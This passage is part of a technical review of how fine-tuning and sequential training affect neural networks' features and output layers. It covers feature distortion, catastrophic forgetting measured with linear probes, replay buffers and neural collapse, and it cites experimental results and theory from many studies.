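Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, found a similar drop in BioCLIP 2, a model that can classify over 800,000 species. Its average accuracy at 20 camera traps was 75.8% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all photographs taken so far cut its accuracy on the next period to 53.2%. Updating fewer parameters and using a loss designed for imbalanced classes raised accuracy to 82.2%, and Jeon and colleagues list a logit offset among the techniques that can help further. Several of these researchers also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of absent classes, because other species were rare rather than absent and the backgrounds changed too.

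In contrast, prompt tuning leaves the image features unchanged. CLIP makes each output row by passing a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" through a text encoder. CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, replaces the general part of the phrase ("a photo of a") with numbers learned from a few labelled images. *Adapting Vision-Language Models to Open Classes via Test-Time Prompt Tuning* (2024) reports that CoOp's accuracy on classes missing from those images was 11.8% lower than CLIP's, averaged over 11 datasets.

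*DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same two-factor split to CoOp on a dataset of cars and found that tuning made both factors worse: the model was less able to tell trained classes from new ones and to tell new classes apart. The features were frozen, so all of the damage must come from the rows. In ordinary fine-tuning, the rows for absent classes move almost in parallel, but a changed prompt passes through the text encoder with each class name and can move every row differently, which an offset can't undo.

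Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the original model for the parts of the task that tuning damages. The original CLIP predicts whether an image belongs to a trained class or a new one. The tuned prompt then classifies the images assigned to trained classes, and the original prompt classifies the rest. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) also divides the task into these two stages.

Models that generate text show a related bias towards the kind of answer they were last trained to give. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) took models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. Training the whole language model reduced accuracy on eight unrelated benchmarks by an average of 23.3 points. After training on counting, the models became more likely to produce number words even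 when describing a picture, and benchmark accuracy fell more where this bias was larger.

They kept the output layer frozen, so the preference for numbers had to come from changes in the hidden states, as it did in the image classifiers with frozen output layers. The results depended heavily on which earlier layers they trained. Updating only the attention projections, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the input, cut the loss to 0.6 points and kept most of the improvement on the new skills.

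Some of the lost accuracy also came back when Zhu and colleagues trained the models on the next skill, even though that training included no examples from the benchmarks. This recovery would be hard to explain if training on counting had erased those abilities.

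## When does fine-tuning damage the features themselves?

Fine-tuning can damage the features when the output layer starts wrong for the new task, because that layer's weights and errors determine how the earlier layers change. Most classifiers fine-tuned on half of their classes kept or improved their features, but their output layers already fitted those features before fine-tuning. A network adapted to a new task often gets a new output layer with random weights, and the earlier layers then change to suit those weights.

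### How a bad output layer distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this process in a two-layer linear network. (They are a different group from the Kumar and colleagues who studied grokking.) The network predicts a number, v·Bx, where the matrix B turns the input x into features and v contains the output weights. With squared error, a training step of size η on an example with correct answer y changes B by

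ΔB = 2η (y − v·Bx) v xᵀ.

Fine-tuning changes the features a lot if the error or the output weights are large. The change affects only the directions in which the training inputs vary. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features of u stay the same.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the network has a single pre-trained feature with weights b = (1, 1). This feature is perfect, since an output weight of v = 1 gives the correct answer for every input. Now suppose every training input is (1, 0), with correct answer 1, and random initialisation sets v to 3. The network predicts 3, so the error is −2. The first step changes b₁ by −12η but v by only −4η, and b₂ doesn't change.

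With small steps, training ends near b = (0.35, 1) and v = 2.85. The network gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it predicts 2.85 for (0, 1) instead of 1. No single output weight can fix both, because the correct weight is 2.85 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Starting v at 0 does less harm, and the final prediction for (0, 1) is 0.79, but the feature still changes. If a researcher freezes the feature and fits v first, v becomes 1, the error is zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing.

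Stopping early doesn't help either. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant, so v falls only from 3 to 2.85 and the prediction for (0, 1) is wrong throughout. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. At every moment of fine-tuning, the error L on a new distribution satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here φ measures how far the initial output weights are from the correct ones, k is the number of features, and w\* is the correct overall weight vector. The factor cos θ reflects how much the pre-trained features depend on directions missing from the training data, and σ measures how much the new inputs vary in their least variable direction. The last term, ε, is the error in the pre-trained features, so the bound guarantees harm only if those features were good.

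### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Kumar and colleagues then compared three ways of adapting pre-trained image models. They tested each on new images of the same kind as the training data and on ten test sets of a different kind, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Method | Accuracy on the same kind of data | Accuracy on different data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
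| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fitting the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network gave the best average on both kinds of data. Most of the advantage of training only the output layer over full fine-tuning came from three of the ten test sets, all for networks that started from CLIP. For the model trained on sketches, accuracy on other image styles was 79.7% with only the output layer trained and 55.5% after full fine-tuning. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

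They also found that, in one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. Fitting the output layer first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The features of familiar animals moved more in both cases, which agrees with the theory, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear model, where the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data don't move at all.

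Neither test shows that the features lost information. The features of unfamiliar images might still separate the classes, while the output layer has adapted to how the features of familiar images moved. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results with a refitted output layer support this possibility. Testing whether the features are worse requires a probe.

### Testing for lost concepts

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, ran such a test on CLIP. They fine-tuned it on one dataset and fitted new linear probes for the others, before and after. For another dataset D, they calculated

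Δ(D) = probe accuracy on D after fine-tuning − probe accuracy on D before.

They call it concept forgetting when Δ is negative. Fine-tuning can leave CLIP's image features misaligned with its class-name rows, but this doesn't affect a new probe, so Δ measures forgetting in the features themselves. The table shows Δ averaged over the other datasets, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Output layer fitted first | Output layer first, penalty on weight changes | Output layer first, penalty on feature changes |
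|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −8.76 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −5.72 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | −1.60 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Average of all ten datasets tested | −4.37 | −2.59 | +0.29 | +0.86 |

Fine-tuning damaged the features themselves, at least as far as a linear classifier can use them. A random output layer cannot be the whole cause, because ordinary fine-tuning here started with an output layer built from CLIP's embeddings of the class names. Fitting the output layer before fine-tuning removed less than half of the average loss.

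### Holding the features in place

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Mukhoti and colleagues propose. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for moving the features away from their pre-trained values:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σ_i ‖Φ(x_i) − Φ₀(x_i)‖².

Φ₀(x_i) and Φ(x_i) are the original and current networks' features for training image i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on the new task was only slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On SVHN, fitting the output layer first and then fine-tuning with the penalty gave 96.95%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

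The penalty uses only images from the new task, yet it also kept the features of other datasets close to their original values. It works much less well if Φ includes only the last layer, possibly because earlier layers can change in ways that cancel out on the training images but not on others. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore combine features from several depths. The penalty also preserves any biases in the original network.

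Several models showed these losses. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, average probe accuracy on five other datasets fell by 3.02 points for the CLIP model in the table and by 2.33 points for a larger CLIP model. Mukhoti and colleagues also compared sizes in two other model families, and the larger models lost less there too.

### Why fitting the output layer first can fail

If the new task requires a feature the network lacks, even the best output layer for the frozen features is wrong. Boursier and Flammarion studied this case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. In their main experiment, a network already had 20 of the features the task needed and had to learn one more from 4,000 examples. While the hidden layer is frozen, the output weights on the old features compensate for the missing one. Once the network learns the new feature,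 those weights must change again, and the old features change along with them.

Boursier and Flammarion measured the damage by refitting the output layer and testing the network on its original task. Fitting the output layer first delayed the damage, but the network ended up with about as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. Training the output layer much faster than the hidden layer caused almost no damage, because the output weights readjust before the old features have moved far. A hidden neuron that starts with very small weights can still turn quickly towards the missing feature. Penalizing changes to the hidden weights also worked well, though both methods needed more passes through the data.

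Kumar and colleagues had tried similar methods on their animal dataset and found a different ranking. Accuracy on unfamiliar animals was 77.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.4% with a tenfold learning rate for the output layer, 80.0% with a penalty on weight changes and 82.6% with the output layer fitted first. That task may have required few new features. A tenfold difference in learning rates is also far from the limit that Boursier and Flammarion analysed, in which the output layer adapts instantly.

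How well the new output layer fits before fine-tuning also affects how much the features change. In an example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a linear output layer on frozen features reached 92% training accuracy in one setting and 78% in another, while a small nonlinear one reached 99% and 95%. With the nonlinear layer, the features changed less in fine-tuning and the final models generalised better. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) finds that training the output layer first lengthens its weight rows, which also reduces feature change. Longer rows can make the model's probabilities less accurate, but rescaling the logits corrects this.

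Large initial weights in a new output layer can also leave a network with little benefit from pre-training. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a linear network in which each feature has one hidden weight and one output weight. In this network, fine-tuning favours features that were strong after pre-training, but large initial output weights override this preference. The researchers also pre-trained an image classifier on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on two others. Scaling down the output layer's weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy on new images when the amount of fine-tuning data was intermediate. They did not test whether the network could still recognise the original 98 classes.

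### Almost parallel hidden states in a language model

Fine-tuning may damage a language model's features even when it changes them little overall. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging how sentences relate, solving maths problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The hidden states changed little, with a cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning of 0.996 to 0.999 at layer 7 of 26, and 0.960 to 0.980 at layer 22.

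Even with a cosine of 0.96, a vector that keeps its length has moved by about 28% of that length. But a change this large may not matter to a particular task. At layer 7, after Chopra subtracted the average movement, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variation. Changes this concentrated could leave distinctions along other directions intact.

The sparse autoencoder's descriptions, which represent a hidden state by a few active entries, changed more, especially in later layers. Descriptions from before and after training on sentence relations had a similarity of 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. An entry is active only above a threshold, so a very small change in the hidden state can switch it off. If the threshold is 1, for example, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 is enough.

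Chopra also pushed the original hidden states along the main directions of change, one at a time, and counted which entries switched on or off. This test did not compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Some affected entries had no obvious connection to the task, such as entries for computer code after training on sentence relations. That result rests on four of the ten entries examined. The claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is also weak. It compares 30 entries at layer 7 with 10 at layer 22, but the study took ten entries for each direction selected, so these totals only reflect the number of directions. The study included no probes and no tests of lost abilities, so it shows that fine-tuning changed the sparse descriptions, not that the model lost the corresponding features.

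### Which fine-tuning is risky?

The better the original features, the more fine-tuning can damage them. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pre-trained model, full fine-tuning was more accurate on unfamiliar animals than training only the output layer (71% versus 66%). It was also more accurate when the test data closely resembled the training data, with 92.3% versus 82.7% on a near-copy of CIFAR-10's test set.

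Lowering the learning rate for the whole network does not fully protect the features. The distortion occurs in the linear theory even though that theory assumes infinitely small steps. In both that theory and Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, how fast the earlier layers learn relative to the output layer matters more than the overall learning rate.

Longer training usually moves the features further, but not always. In Chopra's experiment, the similarity of the sparse descriptions at layer 22 was 0.740 after 400 examples of sentence relations and kept falling until training ended at 2,000 examples. But when Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images with a penalty on weight changes, probe accuracy on other datasets dropped early and then largely recovered.

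The effect of distance between datasets is harder to predict. In the linear model, features change only for inputs that overlap with the training data. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a similar result for a two-layer nonlinear network with separate neurons for each task. Ordinary fine-tuning on one task makes this network forget other tasks with similar feature directions.

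In their theory, a network trained on a weaker model's outputs keeps those features if the other tasks have enough neurons and overlap little with the target task's inputs. But this method also draws nearly all its training inputs from the target task's subspace, while the ordinary fine-tuning they compare it with uses inputs from every direction. This difference in inputs could explain some or all of the benefit. They also tested the theory only on synthetic data.

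Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning on digits damaged the features for cars, textures and satellite images far more than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 did, although both digit datasets, like CIFAR-10, have ten classes. Tasks that look unrelated may still depend on overlapping features, because all images pass through the same early layers. Visual similarity is therefore a poor guide to which abilities fine-tuning will damage, and probing the other tasks before and after fine-tuning is more reliable.

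## How much of an old task survives in the features after training on new ones?

The features usually retain more of an old task than the output does, but most of what survives is knowledge that the network also gains from other tasks. In networks trained from scratch, the features also lose most of the gains specific to one task. This evidence comes from continual learning, where a network trains on a series of tasks, usually without the data from earlier ones.

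Neural networks trained on new tasks tend to lose old abilities quickly and drastically, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that the effects don't cancel out, even after a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks if training mixes them, so the cause isn't a lack of capacity.

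### Three set-ups

The three common set-ups differ in what the network must determine at test time. Suppose the ten handwritten digits are split into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). In task-incremental learning, the network is told which pair a digit belongs to and chooses between those two. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told the pair, but every task has the same possible answers, such as "even" and "odd". In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all ten digits, so it must also distinguish digits that never occurred in the same task, such as 0 and 3.

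The reasons accuracy on an old task can drop depend on the training set-up. Networks for task-incremental learning often have a separate output layer for each task. The old output layers get no gradient from new tasks, so accuracy on an old task falls only because the features have changed and no longer match its output layer. In class-incremental learning, old classes also compete with new ones for the prediction, as classes absent from the fine-tuning data do after fine-tuning.

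### Two kinds of forgetting

Let OUT(i, j) be the accuracy of the network's own output on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i. Let LP(i, j) be the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the features at that point, using data from task j. Then, for a later task i,

output forgetting = OUT(j, j) − OUT(i, j),

feature forgetting = LP(j, j) − LP(i, j).

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. If training on a new task only reorders the features, the old output layer can fail completely even though feature forgetting is zero.

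### Which layers forget?

In *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020) looked for forgetting at different depths of a network. They trained networks on five tasks of two classes each, in the class-incremental set-up. They then froze the layers up to a chosen depth, reset the remaining layers and retrained them on all ten classes at once. On MNIST, the retrained networks performed as well as one trained on all classes from the start, so only the output layer had forgotten. On SVHN, performance dropped once the frozen layers included the fourth of six stages, and on CIFAR-10, once they included the second. Some of this drop may not be forgetting, because a network that never trained on cats and ships together may never have learned the features that best distinguish them.

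Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three kinds of image classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They used CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale, to compare features before and after the second task. The early layers barely changed, but the later ones changed a lot. Resetting the later layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the first task's accuracy. In another test, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of all layers together.

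| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network, after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| New linear classifier on all layers, after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| The same classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The new classifier recovered between 83% and 96% of the lost accuracy. But it could also use early layers, and it relied on them more after the second task, so this recovery doesn't show that the last layer's features had survived.

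Davari and colleagues probed each stage of a ResNet separately in the same two-task experiment. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last stage fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probes on the first two stages improved by about a point. The last stage's features before and after training on the second task had a CKA similarity of 0.22, so they had changed a lot with little harm to the first task. That weakens the conclusion of Ramasesh and colleagues that sequential training erases the parts of feature space that earlier tasks used.

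The gap was wider after ten tasks. Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each and, after training on all ten, tested the network on the first task, where guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Own output, after task 1 | Own output, after task 10 | New probe, after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
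| ResNet-101 | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

They concluded that the features lose far less of the old task than the output suggests. Neither their experiments nor those of Ramasesh and colleagues included a network trained on the other tasks but never on the first, so the final features' 64.8% accuracy on the first task might come from learning to recognise shapes and textures in the nine other sets of photographs.

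### Comparing the loss with the gain

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that a loss should be compared with what the network gained from the task in the first place. If r(i, j) is either kind of accuracy, the relative forgetting of task j after n more tasks is

[r(j, j) − r(j+n, j)] / [r(j, j) − r(j−1, j)].

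Suppose a task has five classes. The network's output scores 20% before training on the task, 70% just afterwards and 25% at the end of training. It loses 45 of the 50 points it gained, so its relative forgetting is 90%. A probe scores 50%, 72% and 53% at those times. It loses only 19 points, but it gained only 22, so its relative forgetting is 86%. The probe starts higher because earlier tasks have produced useful features, whereas the output layer starts at chance because it hasn't been trained on this task.

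Hess and colleagues tested this on MiniImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 19 of the tasks, one after another, and held out the last to test how useful the features were for a new task. At test time, the network chose only among the five classes of the task being tested. They repeated the experiment with five random splits.

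For most tasks, output accuracy and probe accuracy both lost nearly all of their gains. The first few tasks were different, especially the first. Probe accuracy on the first task stopped falling after the network had trained on one or two more, while output accuracy kept dropping.

Relative forgetting is noisy when the gain is small, because it divides by that gain. If a task raises probe accuracy by two points, a one-point error changes the result by 50 percentage points. The gains in these experiments were large enough that this made little difference, as a second test shows.

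### A network that skips one task

To find out why the first tasks seemed to last, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. They then subtracted its probe accuracy on that task from the accuracy of the network trained on the full sequence. Any positive difference reflects information that the network could have learned only from the omitted task.

| Task | Advantage just after training on it | Advantage after all 19 tasks |
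|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 15.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 15.3 | 1.2 |

The average advantage from having trained on a task shrank from about 15 points to one. By the end, that training made almost no difference to how well the features separated the task's classes. All nine final differences are positive, so a small advantage may remain, but most are no larger than their standard errors.

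The first task seemed to last because the network learned features from it that every later task also needed. This test can't show whether the network kept those features throughout or lost and relearned them, since either would give a difference near zero.

The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, though the effects were smaller. It also held when a nearest-neighbour classifier replaced the linear probe, so the finding doesn't depend on how the researchers trained their probes.

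### What forgetting costs

Feature forgetting would matter less if it removed only details useful for one task. To test whether it does, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task, joined the features of all the copies into one long vector and trained a probe on it. This ensemble keeps the features the network learned on each task, including any it later forgot.

On the task kept out of training, the ensemble's features ended 36.5 points above those of an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points for the ordinary network. Most of each gain came from the first task, which the two share. After that task, accuracy improved by 27.4% with the ensemble and 9.3% without it. These seem to be relative improvements on an accuracy of about 64%, because they wouldn't fit the totals otherwise. The ensemble has many more features for a probe to use, but it stayed well ahead when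 the researchers compressed it to the original number of features. The features lost from old tasks would therefore have helped with new ones.

Preventing forgetting isn't enough to get this benefit. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, forgot nothing, but its features ended only 19.5 points above the untrained network's. Features built for one task were of little use for another. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new images, ended 32.1 points above the untrained network. It also kept some information specific to the sixth task, the one Hess and colleagues used to compare methods in the exclusion test.

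The claim that features resist forgetting therefore holds in one sense. Someone who wants an old ability back and still has labelled examples can retrain the output layer, regardless of which task produced the features. The gap between 64.8% and 20.8% is useful for that purpose, but it isn't evidence that the network has retained what it learned from the old task.

### Forgetting with fixed features

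Output forgetting doesn't require the features to change at all. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu analysed a network that learns the first task normally, then freezes its features and trains only a shared output layer on the second. A training step of size η on new images x_i changes the logits of an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ_i [φ(x)·φ(x_i)] ∂L/∂f(x_i),

where L is the loss. If the old image's features are orthogonal to those of all the new images, its logits stay the same. If the second task is identical to the first, they change but do no harm. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and experiments that gradually blended one task's images and labels into another's agreed.

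Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate two kinds of similarity. In a simplified version of their theory for very wide networks, the features are again fixed, and the error on the first task's training data after learning the second is

2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

The first term measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features, and the second measures how similarly they use them. With γ_RF = 0.8 and γ_rule = 0.7, the error is 0.2. If the tasks rely on the same features but follow different rules, with γ_rule = 0.1, the error is 1.4, worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. A probe would show no feature forgetting in either case.

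### Pre-training and size

Large pre-trained networks can forget very little even at the output. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pre-trained image models on about 14 million photographs, then trained them on one half of CIFAR-10 followed by the other. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first half, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Over ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the larger model lost 1.8% on average.

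The study didn't use probes, but output accuracy on the old classes was so high that the features must still have separated them well. It is unknown whether the features kept anything specific to the first task, because pre-training alone may have been enough to separate those classes.

Better starting accuracy doesn't explain the result, because pre-trained ResNets still forgot less when the researchers stopped their training early, so that they were no better on the first task than ResNets trained from scratch. In pre-trained networks, especially larger ones, the features of different classes were also closer to orthogonal, which should reduce forgetting according to the fixed-feature formula.

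Hess and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they started from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, which covers almost the same kinds of image as their tasks. Its probe accuracy began high but soon fell during training. The two studies differ in model size, optimiser and number of tasks. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer also tried many learning rates and stopping points and reported the best trade-offs, so their figures show what careful tuning can achieve.

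It is less certain that network size alone protects against forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found no clear benefit from size in networks trained from scratch. Davari and colleagues argue that output accuracy doesn't show the benefit, since quadrupling the width of their ResNet-18 raised final probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5% but hardly changed output accuracy. However, a wider network might also score higher on a task it had never trained on, so this isn't clear evidence of better retention. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a case where longer training eliminated the advantage of larger networks.

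Recent tests on language models are also mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size did substantially worse on earlier benchmarks when they reached high accuracy on the new task.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting in the Pythia models fell from as much as 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 nats at 12 billion. The paper attributes the difference to how little new text the large models received for their size, and calls their forgetting "deferred rather than absent" because it grew with more training. The paper locates the forgetting in the output rows of tokens that don't occur in the new data, the language-model counterpart of absent classes. A change to the optimiser reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9% in seven models.

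### Sudden drops when the task changes

Accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply when a new task begins and then partly recovers, a pattern called the stability gap. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, asked whether the features or the output layer cause it. They trained a ResNet-18 in the class-incremental set-up, with 2,000 stored images from old tasks mixed into the training data. After every epoch, they tested the network's output layer and a nearest-class-mean classifier on the same features. The drop is the largest fall in accuracy on an old task during training on a new one, as a share of the earlier accuracy.

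| Dataset | Drop, own output | Drop, nearest class mean | Final average accuracy, own output | Final average accuracy, nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0% | 13.9% | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 61.6% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 49.2% | 12.1% | 32.4% | 51.2% |

Most of the sudden drop therefore comes from the output layer, which increasingly assigned old images to the newest task's classes. The class averages in the table came from all the old training images, which a continual learner wouldn't have. With averages from the stored images alone, the drop on five-task CIFAR-100 was 23.9%, still less than half the drop in the network's own output. Because the researchers tested only at the end of each epoch, they could have missed a brief drop in the features during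 the first few training steps.

These results are compatible with those of Hess and colleagues, who removed the competition between tasks by letting the network choose only among one task's classes. They also stored no old images in their main experiments, so only the overlap between tasks protected the features.

Training a new task's output layer before the rest of the network reduced feature distortion in fine-tuning, but it has had mixed results in reducing forgetting. In two-task experiments by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, training the new output layer alone for up to five epochs reduced forgetting in all three kinds of network. Łapacz and colleagues found no benefit. In their experiments, the network chooses among old and new classes together, so even a well-fitted new output layer can give old images higher scores than the old output layers do.

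## Why does a small store of old examples protect the features but not the output layer?

A few old examples are enough to keep the average features of old classes apart, but the output layer can't learn from them how much the rest of each class varies. Researchers call the store a replay buffer and mix its examples into the training data for each new task. The network learns to classify the stored examples correctly but still misclassifies many other old images, including some that a linear probe could classify from the same features. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured this difference between the network and the probe at a range of buffer sizes and explained it with a mathematical model of late training.

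### Forgetting at different buffer sizes

They split each of three image datasets into ten tasks and trained networks on the tasks in sequence.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Pre-trained on ImageNet? | Passes through the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 11 million | No | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 86 million | Yes | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 11 million | No | 200 |
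| CUB-200 (bird species) | ResNet-50 | 24 million | Yes | 80 |

The buffer held the same percentage of images from every old task, and each training batch contained equal numbers from all tasks so far. After the last task, Lanzillotta and colleagues compared output forgetting with feature forgetting, which they measured with linear probes trained on all the data.

Small buffers prevented most feature forgetting. Output forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two disappeared only when the buffer contained nearly all the old data. The gap was large when the tasks shared an output layer and much smaller when each task had its own. It also appeared with three other replay methods on CIFAR-100. The pre-trained networks showed almost no feature forgetting even with tiny buffers, but this may be due more to pre-training than to replay.

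The paper gives exact figures for a harder version of the CIFAR-100 test, with four tasks of 25 classes, a 5% buffer, and features reduced to ten numbers before the output layer.

| Set-up | Output forgetting | Feature forgetting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 points | 26.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

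The features lost between 15 and 35 points, so a small buffer doesn't protect them in every network. Ten numbers may be too few to represent 100 classes.

The differences also partly reflect how the researchers measured them. The probe learned from all the old images, but the output layer had only 5% of them by the end. In the class-incremental set-up, the output layer also chose among 25 classes after the first task and 100 after the last, which lowers accuracy even if nothing is forgotten. The domain-incremental set-up avoids the growing number of classes, and its difference is less than half as large.

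### Neural collapse

The explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It emerges when training continues after a classifier gets every training example right. The features of each class shrink towards the class average. The averages of K classes become equally far from their common centre, and the cosine between any two, measured from that centre, becomes −1/(K − 1). They form a shape called a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The output layer's rows line up with these averages, and the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to an example's features.

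Because the centred averages add up to zero, they span a space S of only K − 1 dimensions. The output rows also lie in S, so the part of a feature vector perpendicular to S has no effect on the output. With 100 classes and 512 features, that part has 413 dimensions.

Collapse is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before the network has fitted every training example. It may also be limited to the training data. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found that test images did not collapse in the same way, and that in several settings stronger collapse on training images was associated with worse test performance.

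Collapse takes another form when some classes have far fewer examples than others. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified network in which training can choose the features freely instead of computing them from images. They proved that the best solution with balanced classes is the simplex. With enough imbalance, the output rows of the rare classes merge, and the network can no longer tell those classes apart. They predicted this effect, which they call minority collapse, from the model before confirming it in experiments.

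In the extreme case, without replay, old classes have no examples at all. The loss then moves their output-layer rows almost in parallel, as it does for classes absent from fine-tuning. The differences between these rows shrink mainly through weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Short fine-tuning hardly affects those differences, but very long training erases them.

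Lanzillotta and colleagues avoided minority collapse by giving every task an equal share of each batch. With a 5% buffer, each stored image then appears 20 times as often as each new one, which may make the stored images easier to memorise. They did find that smaller buffers produced stronger collapse.

### What happens to old features without replay

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how much of each class's centred average lay in S, the space that affects the logits. Soon after a new task began, this part fell almost to zero for the old classes, about as low as for classes the network had not yet trained on. They therefore assume that forgotten data behave like data the network has never seen.

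If an old class's average feature vector is perpendicular to S, its images give every current class the same average logit, apart from the constants in b. The network can still be confident about individual images, because their features vary within S around that average.

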